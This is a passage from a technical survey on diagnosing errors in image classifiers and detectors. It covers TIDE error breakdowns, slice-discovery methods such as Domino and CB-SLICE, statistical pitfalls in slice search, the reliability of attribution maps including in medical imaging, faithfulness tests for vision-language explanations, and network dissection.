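1. It accepts answers that are correct under an overlapping class definition, such as "tusker" for an African elephant, and answers that name another object in the picture.
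2. It looks up whether the answer and the correct class belong to the same one of 161 hand-made groups of similar classes.
3. It retrieves the ten most similar training images to find out whether the picture shows something like the answer. If so, a second network checks whether the object's real class is missing from the list of a thousand.
4. It checks whether the human panel had marked the picture as an unusual example of its class.
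5. It checks whether the answer and the correct class form one of 1,019 pairs that often appear together in other pictures, such as skis and a ski mask.

Errors that pass through all five steps count as unexplained. For ViT-3B, the software left 62 of the 378 mistakes unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73.1 percent of the others. It matched the panel on 192 of 242 mistakes involving similar classes, but on only 7 of 52 involving misleading surroundings. Software like this can track how the mix of errors changes from one model to the next, but it detects shortcuts poorly.

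Across the 962 models, the unexplained share of errors fell as accuracy rose, so more accurate models also made milder errors. The mix of error types depended heavily on the subject. Confusion between similar classes accounted for up to 88 percent of a model's errors on animals and other organisms, but at most 50 percent on manufactured objects. Misleading surroundings explained a larger share of errors on manufactured objects, up to 15 percent for the best models.

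### Sorting a detector's errors

A detector can be wrong about an object's class, its position or its existence. To sort these errors, software first has to match the output boxes to labelled objects. It does this using the intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels further right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box is 20 pixels to the right, the IoU is 0.33. A common rule counts a detection as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5.

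Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai laid the groundwork for this kind of analysis in *Diagnosing error in object detectors* (2012) by counting how many of a detector's most confident false positives were of each type. In *TIDE* (2020), Bolya, Foley and colleagues point out several drawbacks of this approach. The result depends on how many false positives the investigator includes, someone has to define groups of similar classes by hand, and missed objects need a separate analysis. Counting also gives every error equal weight, although a confident false positive lowers the overall score more than a low-confidence one.

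TIDE, the software that Bolya and colleagues developed, measures the cost of each error type instead. It corrects all errors of one type, leaves the others as they are, and recalculates the detector's score. The score is average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all confidence thresholds, averaged over all classes, with a maximum of 100. If $AP$ is the original score and $AP_o$ the score after correction $o$, the cost of the error type is

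$$\Delta AP_o = AP_o - AP$$

The table gives the costs for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, which scored 61.7 on COCO.

| Error type | What went wrong | Correction | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5, but wrong class | Change the class | 3.3 |
| Localisation | Right class, but IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Move the box | 6.2 |
| Both | Wrong class and IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Delete the box | 1.2 |
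| Duplicate | Second box on an object already found | Delete the box | 0.2 |
| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every labelled object | Delete the box | 4.1 |
| Missed object | No box that the first two corrections could repair | Remove the object from the count | 7.0 |

The gains from making each correction separately add up to 22 points, although the detector was 38.3 points short of a perfect score. Making all the corrections together gains more than this sum because they reinforce one another.

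An earlier toolkit for COCO avoided this mismatch by making the corrections one after another and keeping each in place. Bolya and colleagues show that the importance assigned to each error type then depends on the order of the corrections. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes, of which 50 are correct, 25 mark empty background and 25 are duplicates, so its precision is 50 percent. Deleting the background boxes raises precision to 67 percent, and then deleting the duplicates raises it to 100 percent. This makes the duplicates seem twice as harmful as the background errors, and reversing the order would reverse that result. The COCO toolkit corrected background errors near the end, which made them look more important than they were.

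The breakdown can reveal changes that are not visible in the overall score. Adjusting Mask R-CNN's confidence to how well each object's outline fits raised its score by only 0.2 points. The points lost to localisation errors fell from 9.3 to 7.8, but the model lost more points to classification errors, background errors and missed objects.

The number of points lost to each type of error also depends on how strict the test is. If a correct box needs an IoU of 0.9 instead of 0.5, Mask R-CNN's score drops to 12.0 and localisation becomes by far the largest problem, as the model loses 55.1 points to it. A robot that grasps objects may need this precision, but a doctor looking for tumours can correct a box by hand as long as the system has found the tumour.

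Errors may also depend on an object's size or shape. *Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a tool called Diagnosis, which ranks the objects of each class by size and compares a detector's performance on the smallest 10 percent, the largest 10 percent and three groups in between. It does the same for the ratio of width to height. TIDE can restrict its corrections to objects of one size. In its tests, classification and localisation errors lowered two detectors' overall scores by the same amounts, but one detector was better on medium-sized objects and the other on large ones.

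Label errors also distort this analysis. Bolya and colleagues blamed the annotations for 50 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors on COCO, and for 30 of its 100 most confident localisation errors. Some of these cases depended on definitions, such as whether a mannequin counts as a person.

Even a correctly sorted error may come from an unexpected part of the detector. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) examined the internal steps that lead detectors to miss objects, and found that TIDE's localisation errors mostly come from the component that assigns classes. This can happen if a detector considers several boxes for an object, gives the best-placed one too low a score and outputs a worse one. An engineer who responded to a large performance loss from localisation errors by improving how the detector places boxes would then be working on the wrong part.

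### Domino and the search for error slices

Error types describe what is wrong with an output, but an investigator also needs to know which inputs cause the errors. An error slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which the system errs unusually often. If nobody has labelled that property, as with the patients without a chest drain, comparing error rates between labelled groups won't reveal the slice.

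Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically. *Domino* (2022), by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, is an influential example. Suppose a network was trained on pictures in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, and it now mislabels many outdoor cats as dogs. Domino would look for this slice in three steps.

The first step is to embed every validation image with CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give similar embeddings to a picture and its caption. Embeddings of outdoor cat photos lie near one another and near those of phrases such as "a cat on the grass".

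Next, Domino clusters the images. Ordinary clustering would group pictures that look alike, regardless of whether the network got them right. Domino also takes into account the label $y_i$ and the network's output $\hat{y}_i$ for each image. If $z_i$ is the image's embedding and $S_j$ a candidate slice, Domino adjusts the slices to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

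The factor $P(z_i \mid S_j)$ is large when the image resembles the others in its slice. The last two factors are large when the images in a slice have the same label and the same output. All three are large for a slice of outdoor cats that the network classifies as dogs. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and outputs count relative to appearance, and with $\gamma = 0$ the method would ignore errors.

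In the last step, Domino describes each slice in words. It subtracts the average embedding of the whole class from the average embedding of the slice, which leaves what distinguishes the cats in the slice from other cats. It then searches a large collection of phrases for those whose embeddings point most nearly in the same direction as this difference.

The description comes from CLIP rather than the network under investigation, so a phrase can describe the pictures well and still name something that made no difference to that network. The search also can't distinguish faulty outputs from faulty labels. On COCO, for example, the missing boxes for small objects could show up as a slice of small objects with many false positives.

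### Proposing hypotheses and checking them on image regions

Domino treats each image as a whole, which suits classifiers better than detectors. If a detector misses one of twenty objects in a street scene, the embedding of the whole scene is a poor guide to what was different about that object. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from written hypotheses and checks each one on individual image regions.

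Their method gets its hypotheses in two ways. First, a language model receives a short description of the task and lists conditions likely to be difficult, such as "bicycle at night". Second, a vision-language model describes regions from a sample of the images, and a language model turns recurring features of these descriptions into further hypotheses.

The vision-language model then answers, for each region, whether the hypothesis applies. The method applies softmax to the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" and uses the resulting number between 0 and 1 instead of the bare answer. A clear case of a bicycle hidden behind a person might get 0.95 and a doubtful one 0.6.

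To verify a hypothesis, the method checks whether the error rate rises with this score. It sorts the regions that score above 0.5, moves a window along the list and fits a straight line to the scores and errors inside each window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line's slope exceeds a fixed threshold. The hypothesis "suitcases that will not close" passed. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend, and "cars occluded severely by trees" failed because there were too few examples.

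To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from about 12,000 images and the errors of four detectors. Three researchers defined 21 error slices for detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors in the detection and segmentation parts of the benchmark to slices. The main measure, Precision@10, is the fraction of true members among the ten examples that a method ranks as most typical of a slice. GH-ESD scored 0.73, and the best competitor, HiBug2, scored 0.63. HiBug2 tags each object with attributes and searches for combinations of tags with many errors. A method that uses embeddings of whole images scored 0.28.

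GH-ESD also gave investigators much less to read. It proposed 102 slices, 74 percent of them related to a known slice, and covered 90 percent of the known slices. HiBug2 proposed 3,666 slices, 36 percent of them related to a known slice, and covered 71 percent. Part of the reason for the gap is that tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" don't show that a person is in front of the bicycle.

The benchmark is easier than real diagnosis because Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the known slices with the correct answer, so scattered errors that belong to no slice could not mislead the methods. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone did far better (0.62) than hypotheses from the images alone (0.21). The method may therefore be better at confirming difficulties that people would expect than at finding the peculiarities of a particular network.

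### Wrong concepts and rare combinations

A slice can have a high error rate because the network fails to recognise some feature of its images, or because it recognises every feature but has rarely been trained on them together. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases using a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then computes the label from these predictions alone.

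CB-SLICE takes the images that such a network has misclassified. It sets each concept to "present" and "absent" in turn, records how much the confidence in the label changes, and keeps the concepts with the largest effect for each class. It then groups the images by the network's scores for these concepts, favouring groups in which both the true and the predicted concepts agree. Finally, it changes the concepts again to find which ones determine whether an image belongs to a group, and lists those as the explanation.

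If the concepts listed for a group of errors include wrong predictions, those errors began in the first part of the network. In one such group, each image showed two handwritten digits for the network to add. The network misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so it gave 5 instead of 6. More varied examples of the digit 3 might help.

If the network predicted all the listed concepts correctly, the error arose in the step from concepts to label. In the same dataset, the researchers had coloured red 90 percent of the images that showed two 1s. The network recognised both digits in the uncoloured images but gave the wrong sum, because it had seldom seen two 1s without the colour. More examples of the digit 1 in general would not have fixed this, since the dataset had too few uncoloured images of two 1s together.

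A group of errors can also share both a wrongly predicted concept and a background. CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the network classified as water birds because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94 percent of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds, as are all the medium-sized birds shown at a lake. The background alone did not explain these errors, since the network correctly classified about 80 percent of land birds over water.

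Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with Domino on four datasets with known slices. The table gives Precision@10 for both methods on the same concept bottleneck models.

| Dataset | Known slices | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds over water, water birds over land | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 |
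| MNIST-Sum | Two 1s that are not red, two 2s | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE had an advantage in this comparison because it could use concept labels that Domino did not have. On Waterbirds, these included the background, which defines the known slices. CB-SLICE also needs a concept bottleneck model, so developers with another kind of network would have to train a new model or rebuild the old one around concepts. It also can't name a relevant concept that nobody has thought of.

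Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues report that Domino scored a perfect 1.00 on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 with an ordinary network and at most 0.72 with a concept bottleneck model. One difference is that Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where few birds appear against the unusual background. That is closer to what a developer who doesn't yet know about the problem would have. It suggests that the perfect score depended on validation data in which birds against the unusual background were common.

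### Slices that arise by chance

A search that examines many groups will find some with a high error rate even if errors fall completely at random. Suppose that a system has an error rate of 2 percent and an investigator examines slices of 50 images. A typical slice contains one error. The chance that a slice contains four or more is

$$P(X \ge 4) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{50-k} \approx 0.018$$

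If the average error rate is 2 percent, a search over 1,000 slices of 50 images each will produce about 18 slices with four or more errors by chance. Each has an error rate of at least 8 percent, four times the average, so it can look like a discovery. The expected number is the same even if the slices overlap. Real searches can be much larger. HiBug2 had 3,666 combinations, and *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 439,467 combinations of objects and attributes on an image generator, with 25 pictures for each.

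The simplest protection is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of even one false discovery among 1,000 slices below 5 percent, the investigator can require a probability below 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, for each slice. A slice of 50 images must then contain at least eight errors to be flagged. This stricter threshold also misses more slices with truly high error rates. A slice with a true error rate of 10 percent, five times the average, has only a 12 percent chance of reaching eight errors, compared with a 75 percent chance of reaching the earlier threshold of four.

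A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported slices. Zhang and colleagues tried it with a version of GH-ESD that tests rank correlations instead of slopes, and the results remained stable. This is reassuring because the steepest slope among many small windows can easily be steep by chance.

Fresh images are a better solution when the investigator can get them. If the investigator tests each of the 18 chance slices on 50 new images that match its description, on average only 0.3 slices will again have four or more errors. A real slice with a 10 percent error rate will have four or more errors 75 percent of the time. Developers can get the same effect by splitting their validation images in two, searching one half and testing the slices they find on the other.

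Slices found by methods such as Domino need to be tested on a second set of images. Domino uses the errors to form its slices, so a high error rate within a slice is partly a product of the method. The calculation above assumes that the choice of slices didn't depend on the errors, so it would greatly overstate the significance of Domino's slices.

### From a slice to a correct hypothesis

People usually have to look at a slice and decide what its images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson and colleagues tested how well this works by asking people to examine slices from discovery algorithms and hypothesize where a model performs badly.

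Johnson and colleagues found that a model does not necessarily perform badly on every image that fits a description, even when the description fits most of the images in a slice. Suppose 40 of the 50 images in a slice show bicycles at night. The slice discovery algorithm chose these images partly because the model got them wrong, and the dataset may contain hundreds of other images of bicycles at night that the model recognised without difficulty. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise against judging an algorithm by how many images in a slice match a common description, as earlier work had done.

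They also found that different people formed different hypotheses from the same slice, and they suggest using this disagreement to consider a wider range of possible errors. If the bicycles in the slice are also partly hidden behind people, one person may blame the darkness and another the obstruction. Testing the model on photographs of fully visible bicycles at night and partly hidden bicycles in daylight would show whether it fails because of the darkness, the obstruction, or only the two together.

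## Explaining a single wrong output from its input

An engineer can investigate a single wrong output by looking for the parts of the input that influenced it. An attribution map scores each part of an input by this influence, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the photograph. If a network labels a land bird as a water bird and the map is brightest on the lake behind the bird, the lake may have caused the error.

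The engineer has to choose which output to explain. If a classifier labels a land bird "water bird", the engineer can map what supported the wrong label or what supported the right one. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the engineer can map the low "pedestrian" score at that spot. Each map shows only where the influential pixels are, not whether their colour, texture or shape mattered, or how training made them influential.

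### Three ways to compute a map

The simplest method, occlusion, is to cover part of the picture and see how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes moving a grey square across a picture and recording the classifier's output at each position. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 169 positions, so the network runs 169 times. If its confidence in "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when the square covers the head, the head scores 0.5. Occlusion measures a real effect on the output, but it misses duplicated evidence. If the picture shows two dogs and either would be enough, covering one of them changes little. The network may also react to the grey square itself, since such squares are unusual in photographs.

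Grad-CAM, which *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced, is much faster because it uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which a score changes when some number in the network changes slightly. For each map in the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM averages the gradients of the class score into a single weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. In ResNet-50, the maps are the 7-by-7 ones that the network averages into its embedding, and the weights are the final layer's own weights, apart from a constant factor. Before the negative values disappear, the result for class $c$ at position $(u,v)$ is

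$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\, A_k(u,v)$$

Here $A_k$ is the $k$-th map and $w_{kc}$ is the weight that connects it to the class. Software enlarges the 7-by-7 result to the size of the photograph, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels.

In networks of this design, the values of the map $M_c$ average to the class score, apart from a constant, so a confident wrong answer also comes with high map values. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that such a map spreads the score over the image and so is not independent evidence that the score is right.

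Gradients can also be calculated for the pixels themselves, but they are misleading when the network is nearly certain. At a confidence of 0.999, a small change to any pixel has almost no effect, so even decisive pixels have gradients close to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) addresses this with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual picture. For input $x$, baseline $\bar{x}$ and score $F$, feature $i$ receives

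$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Suppose a toy classifier scores pictures for "horse" using two features, the shape of a horse ($h$) and a photographer's tag ($t$), each 0 if absent and 1 if present:

$$F(h,t) = 0.2h + 0.3t + 0.4ht$$

A picture with both features scores 0.9, and the baseline with neither scores 0. Along the path, both features equal $\alpha$, so their attributions are

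$$IG_h = \int_0^1 (0.2 + 0.4\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.4 \qquad IG_t = \int_0^1 (0.3 + 0.4\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

The two attributions add up to 0.9, the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. This property is called completeness. Removing the tag would lower the score by 0.7, from 0.9 to 0.2, which is more than the tag's attribution of 0.5. This is because the term $0.4ht$ needs both features, and the method splits it between them. Occlusion would give 0.7 for the tag and 0.6 for the horse, which add up to more than the whole score.

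Attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline already contains a tag, the factor $(x_t - \bar{x}_t)$ is zero, and so is the tag's attribution. For the same reason, a black baseline gives black pixels no attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of reasonable-sounding requirements, such as completeness, have integrated gradients as their only solution, but that each set fixes the kind of method and the path in advance.

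### The horse classifier and the photographer's tag

The best-known success of attribution maps involves a classifier that had learned to recognise horses by a tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier that collects statistics on small image patches. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, 81.6 percent for the neural network and 80.5 percent for the older classifier.

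The researchers made maps using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution, until the whole score is divided among the pixels. For the neural network, the map highlighted the horse and rider. For the older classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner, which contained the tag of an online picture collection. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags in years of using the benchmark.

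The map only suggested this explanation, but the researchers confirmed it by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the picture as a horse.

The researchers first found the tag by inspecting individual maps, which takes too long for a whole dataset. They then developed a method to group maps automatically. It computed a map for each test photograph of a horse, reduced it to 20 by 20 values, linked it to the maps most like it, and looked for groups with few links to the rest. It found four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide pictures. Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones in this way.

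The same analysis revealed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. To make pictures square, their software extended the edges by copying the outermost pixels. On pictures of aeroplanes this often produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the added space in other ways lowered the score for "aeroplane".

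Most of the maps that revealed the model's reliance on the tag were for correct answers. An engineer who had made maps only for errors would have seen horses without tags, so the maps could not have highlighted the tag. The tag was also easy to identify because it was small, visible, obviously irrelevant and nearly always in the same place.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Some saliency maps look convincing but have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing the trained weights of an image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The randomised network can't recognise a bird, so a map that stays the same after the weights are replaced can't explain how the trained network recognises one.

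When the researchers scrambled the network's layers, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost immediately, but the outline of the bird remained visible with many layers scrambled, so someone judging by eye might not notice that the network no longer worked.

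In a second check, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the maps from integrated gradients for legitimate ones.

### Planted defects

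Passing these checks is a minimum requirement and doesn't show that a map helps anyone find a defect. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted four kinds of defect and compared maps from about 15 methods. The similarity scores in the table come from a standard measure on which identical pictures score 1.

| Planted defect | What happened to the maps |
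|---|---|
| All birds on a sky background and all dogs in a bamboo forest | They gave weight to the background |
| Wrong labels on 10 percent of the training pictures | They looked much the same whether a picture's label had been right or wrong (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Random numbers in place of some trained weights | Those from guided backpropagation and related methods hardly changed |
| Pictures of a kind absent from training | They often looked like maps from a network trained on such pictures, although most methods ranked the pixels quite differently |

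The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the classifier's labels and maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 when the classifier was sound, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on the background. Some testers still recommended the classifier that relied on the background, although most said the map had not highlighted what they expected.

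The testers rejected the other defective classifiers more firmly, but mainly because the labels were wrong, which they could see without a map. Maps would be most useful for a classifier that gives the right labels for the wrong reasons, and the testers hesitated over that one. However, dogs were a familiar subject, and the researchers note that people may depend more on maps in a subject they know nothing about.

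### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The testers might have done better if they had known what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to every training picture of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They kept only networks that had learned to rely on the signal, meaning that adding it to a picture of another class changed the answer to the class it had been paired with in training at least 85 percent of the time.

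When the researchers knew about a tag or stripes and made maps for pictures containing them, the maps highlighted them. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur. An engineer who doesn't know about a shortcut may look only at pictures without it, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. On such pictures, three of the four attribution methods did produce noticeably different maps for networks that had learned the shortcut and networks that hadn't, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But nothing in those maps indicated a tag, and an engineer with a suspect network seldom has a version without the shortcut for comparison.

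The maps also tended to highlight tags even when the network did not rely on them. Tags have sharp edges and strong contrast, which may be enough to make them stand out in the maps.

In a study of 200 people, researchers told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Each participant saw labels alone or labels with one of three kinds of explanation, then rated a dog classifier from 1 to 5. The table shows the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

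| What participants saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 4 |
| Labels and attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Labels and the most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Labels and scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who knew about the shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts rejected the classifier. These scores measure how strongly an output depends on a concept the user chose in advance, such as "tag". The method works on the network's internal values rather than its input.

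### What the impossibility theorems prove

These experiments leave open whether a better method could solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that satisfy both completeness, as in the horse example, and linearity. Linearity means that when a score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its function would get by itself. Integrated gradients satisfy both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on a rule for dividing a game's winnings among its players.

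A user typically wants to know how the output would change if some feature changed a little. Suppose the feature is the brightness of a watermark, which is 0.6 in the picture and 0 in the baseline, and consider three networks:

- In the first, the score rises steadily from 0, reaches 0.3 at a brightness of 0.6, and goes on rising.
- In the second, the score climbs to 0.5 at a brightness of 0.4 and then falls, passing 0.3 at 0.6.
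- In the third, the score climbs to 0.3 and stays level on both sides of 0.6.

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two scores, which is 0.3 in all three cases. Yet dimming the watermark slightly would lower the score in the first case, raise it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third. Linearity extends the problem to networks with many features. However the network behaves near the picture, its behavior elsewhere between the picture and the baseline can give the attribution any value.

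The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of small changes that the user cares about, as a black image normally does. The family of possible networks must also be rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks are. Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour satisfies

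$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The rule's sensitivity is its guaranteed chance of detecting a dependence that exists, such as dependence on the watermark, and its specificity is its guaranteed chance of correctly finding no dependence. If a rule detects dependence at least 90 percent of the time in every network that has it, then in some networks without it, the rule is right no more than about 10 percent of the time. Ignoring the map and answering "yes" at random 90 percent of the time would do equally well.

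The theorem describes the worst case, and training might rarely produce the networks that cause it. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. In almost all of the experiments, integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the effect of small changes about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover, did better on some tabular datasets but not on images. However, the image tests concerned single pixels, while people read maps by region. This difference may explain how maps could still correctly highlight a whole background of sky or bamboo.

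*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Equally good models, such as those in a Rashomon set, can rely on different features. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore has to change from one model to the next, so an explanation may not hold after retraining.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the network on many changed inputs. For a watermark of ten pixels and a network whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a dependence of a given size more than 90 percent of the time, without false alarms.

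### The case for using maps anyway

Defenders of attribution maps dispute some of the failures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that for every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified, the maps change when the network's weights are randomized. Guided backpropagation, which does modify them, may have failed partly because of the test pictures. In a photograph of a single bird, the bird is the most prominent thing for both a trained and an untrained network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the network with random weights.

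Maps may also help with simpler decisions. *Grad-CAM* reports that its maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations detect unknown shortcuts and concludes that some explanations may be effective.

Even the critics accept that maps can support a suspicion that a network relies on a specific, visible signal. Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps for inputs that contain the suspected signal, and for the class it supposedly favours. Maps can also highlight a tag when the network is sound, so researchers still need to confirm a positive result, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere.

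### Maps beside medical scans

Medical software often displays a heat map next to its output, in the hope that a doctor will notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether these maps contain a usable warning of errors. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one US hospital, then applied them to other X-rays from that hospital and to X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings the networks reported were false positives, so there were many errors to detect.

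The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the map's total by the chest's share of the picture. They then calculated how often a correct finding scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 means the score doesn't help tell them apart. For comparison, they calculated the same figure for the network's confidence. The table shows the results for one of the networks, DenseNet-121, with maps from Grad-CAM.

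| Test hospital | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Combining the two measures was no better than using confidence alone. At equal confidence, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi. An error detector tuned at the training hospital therefore performed worse in Hanoi when it also used the maps.

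How much a map concentrates on the chest is a crude measure. It might reveal that a network relies on a tag in the corner, but a false report of pneumonia will usually be based on something in the lungs, just like a correct one. A radiologist could judge the location more finely, but the maps themselves are imprecise. On findings that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, the brightest point of DenseNet-121's map fell inside the outline only 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for points marked by other radiologists. A misplaced bright spot is therefore weak evidence of an error.

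The evidence from doctors is thin and mostly discouraging. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists viewed maps for a muscle disease, and none agreed that the maps were specific. The maps could still draw attention to a region, but seven people's opinions of a handful of maps don't establish whether anyone would catch more errors with them.

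### Explanations in words

Vision-language models can state reasons for their answers, which seems more informative than a bright patch. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model writes before its answer from a justification that it writes afterwards. Reasoning written first becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can influence what the model answers. A later justification can't have produced the answer, although it may still describe the cause correctly. The paper also notes that common quality scores for explanations measure whether the text supports the answer, is informative and agrees with common sense. None of these requires comparing the text with the picture, so an explanation could score well while describing things that aren't there.

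Reasoning written before the answer isn't necessarily reliable either. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) compared the steps of such reasoning with the images and found that some correct answers followed steps that misdescribed the image, while some wrong answers followed steps that described it accurately. The latter cases could help with diagnosis, because they suggest that the model perceived the scene correctly and went wrong later. But this holds only if the answer depended on the written steps, which many evaluations assume.

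*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) treats a written explanation as a testable claim. The software gets an answer and an explanation from a model, uses an image generator to edit the visible things that the explanation mentions, and then repeats the question. Suppose a model identifies a street as being in London and gives a red bus as the reason. If the answer and the reason stay the same after the bus is changed to green, the explanation fails the test. On 120 questions about photographs, the researchers found substantial gaps between the reasons that several models gave and the things that affected their answers.

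An unchanged answer doesn't always prove that the stated reason was false, because the street may also contain a London phone box, which could be enough to produce the same answer without the bus. A changed answer can also mislead if the image generator has altered more than the bus.

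## Looking inside the network for the cause

If a classifier labels a ski slope "bedroom", an attribution map can highlight a patch of the slope, but an engineer would also want to know whether some part of the network responded as if there were a bed there. Researchers have tried to identify what a network's internal values represent, and to trace errors to those values or to the training examples that shaped them.

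### Labelling single units

Researchers call each filter in a convolutional network a unit, and they call the values in its map activations. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes software that names units automatically. The software takes a trained network and a set of images in which people have labelled colours, textures, objects and their parts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit that matches a labelled concept, it returns that concept.

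For each unit, the software finds the activation level that only 0.5 percent of positions in the whole collection exceed, and marks the regions above it. It then compares these regions with the labelled regions for each concept, using the same overlap measure as for detection boxes. If $M_k(x)$ is the region that unit $k$ marks in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is

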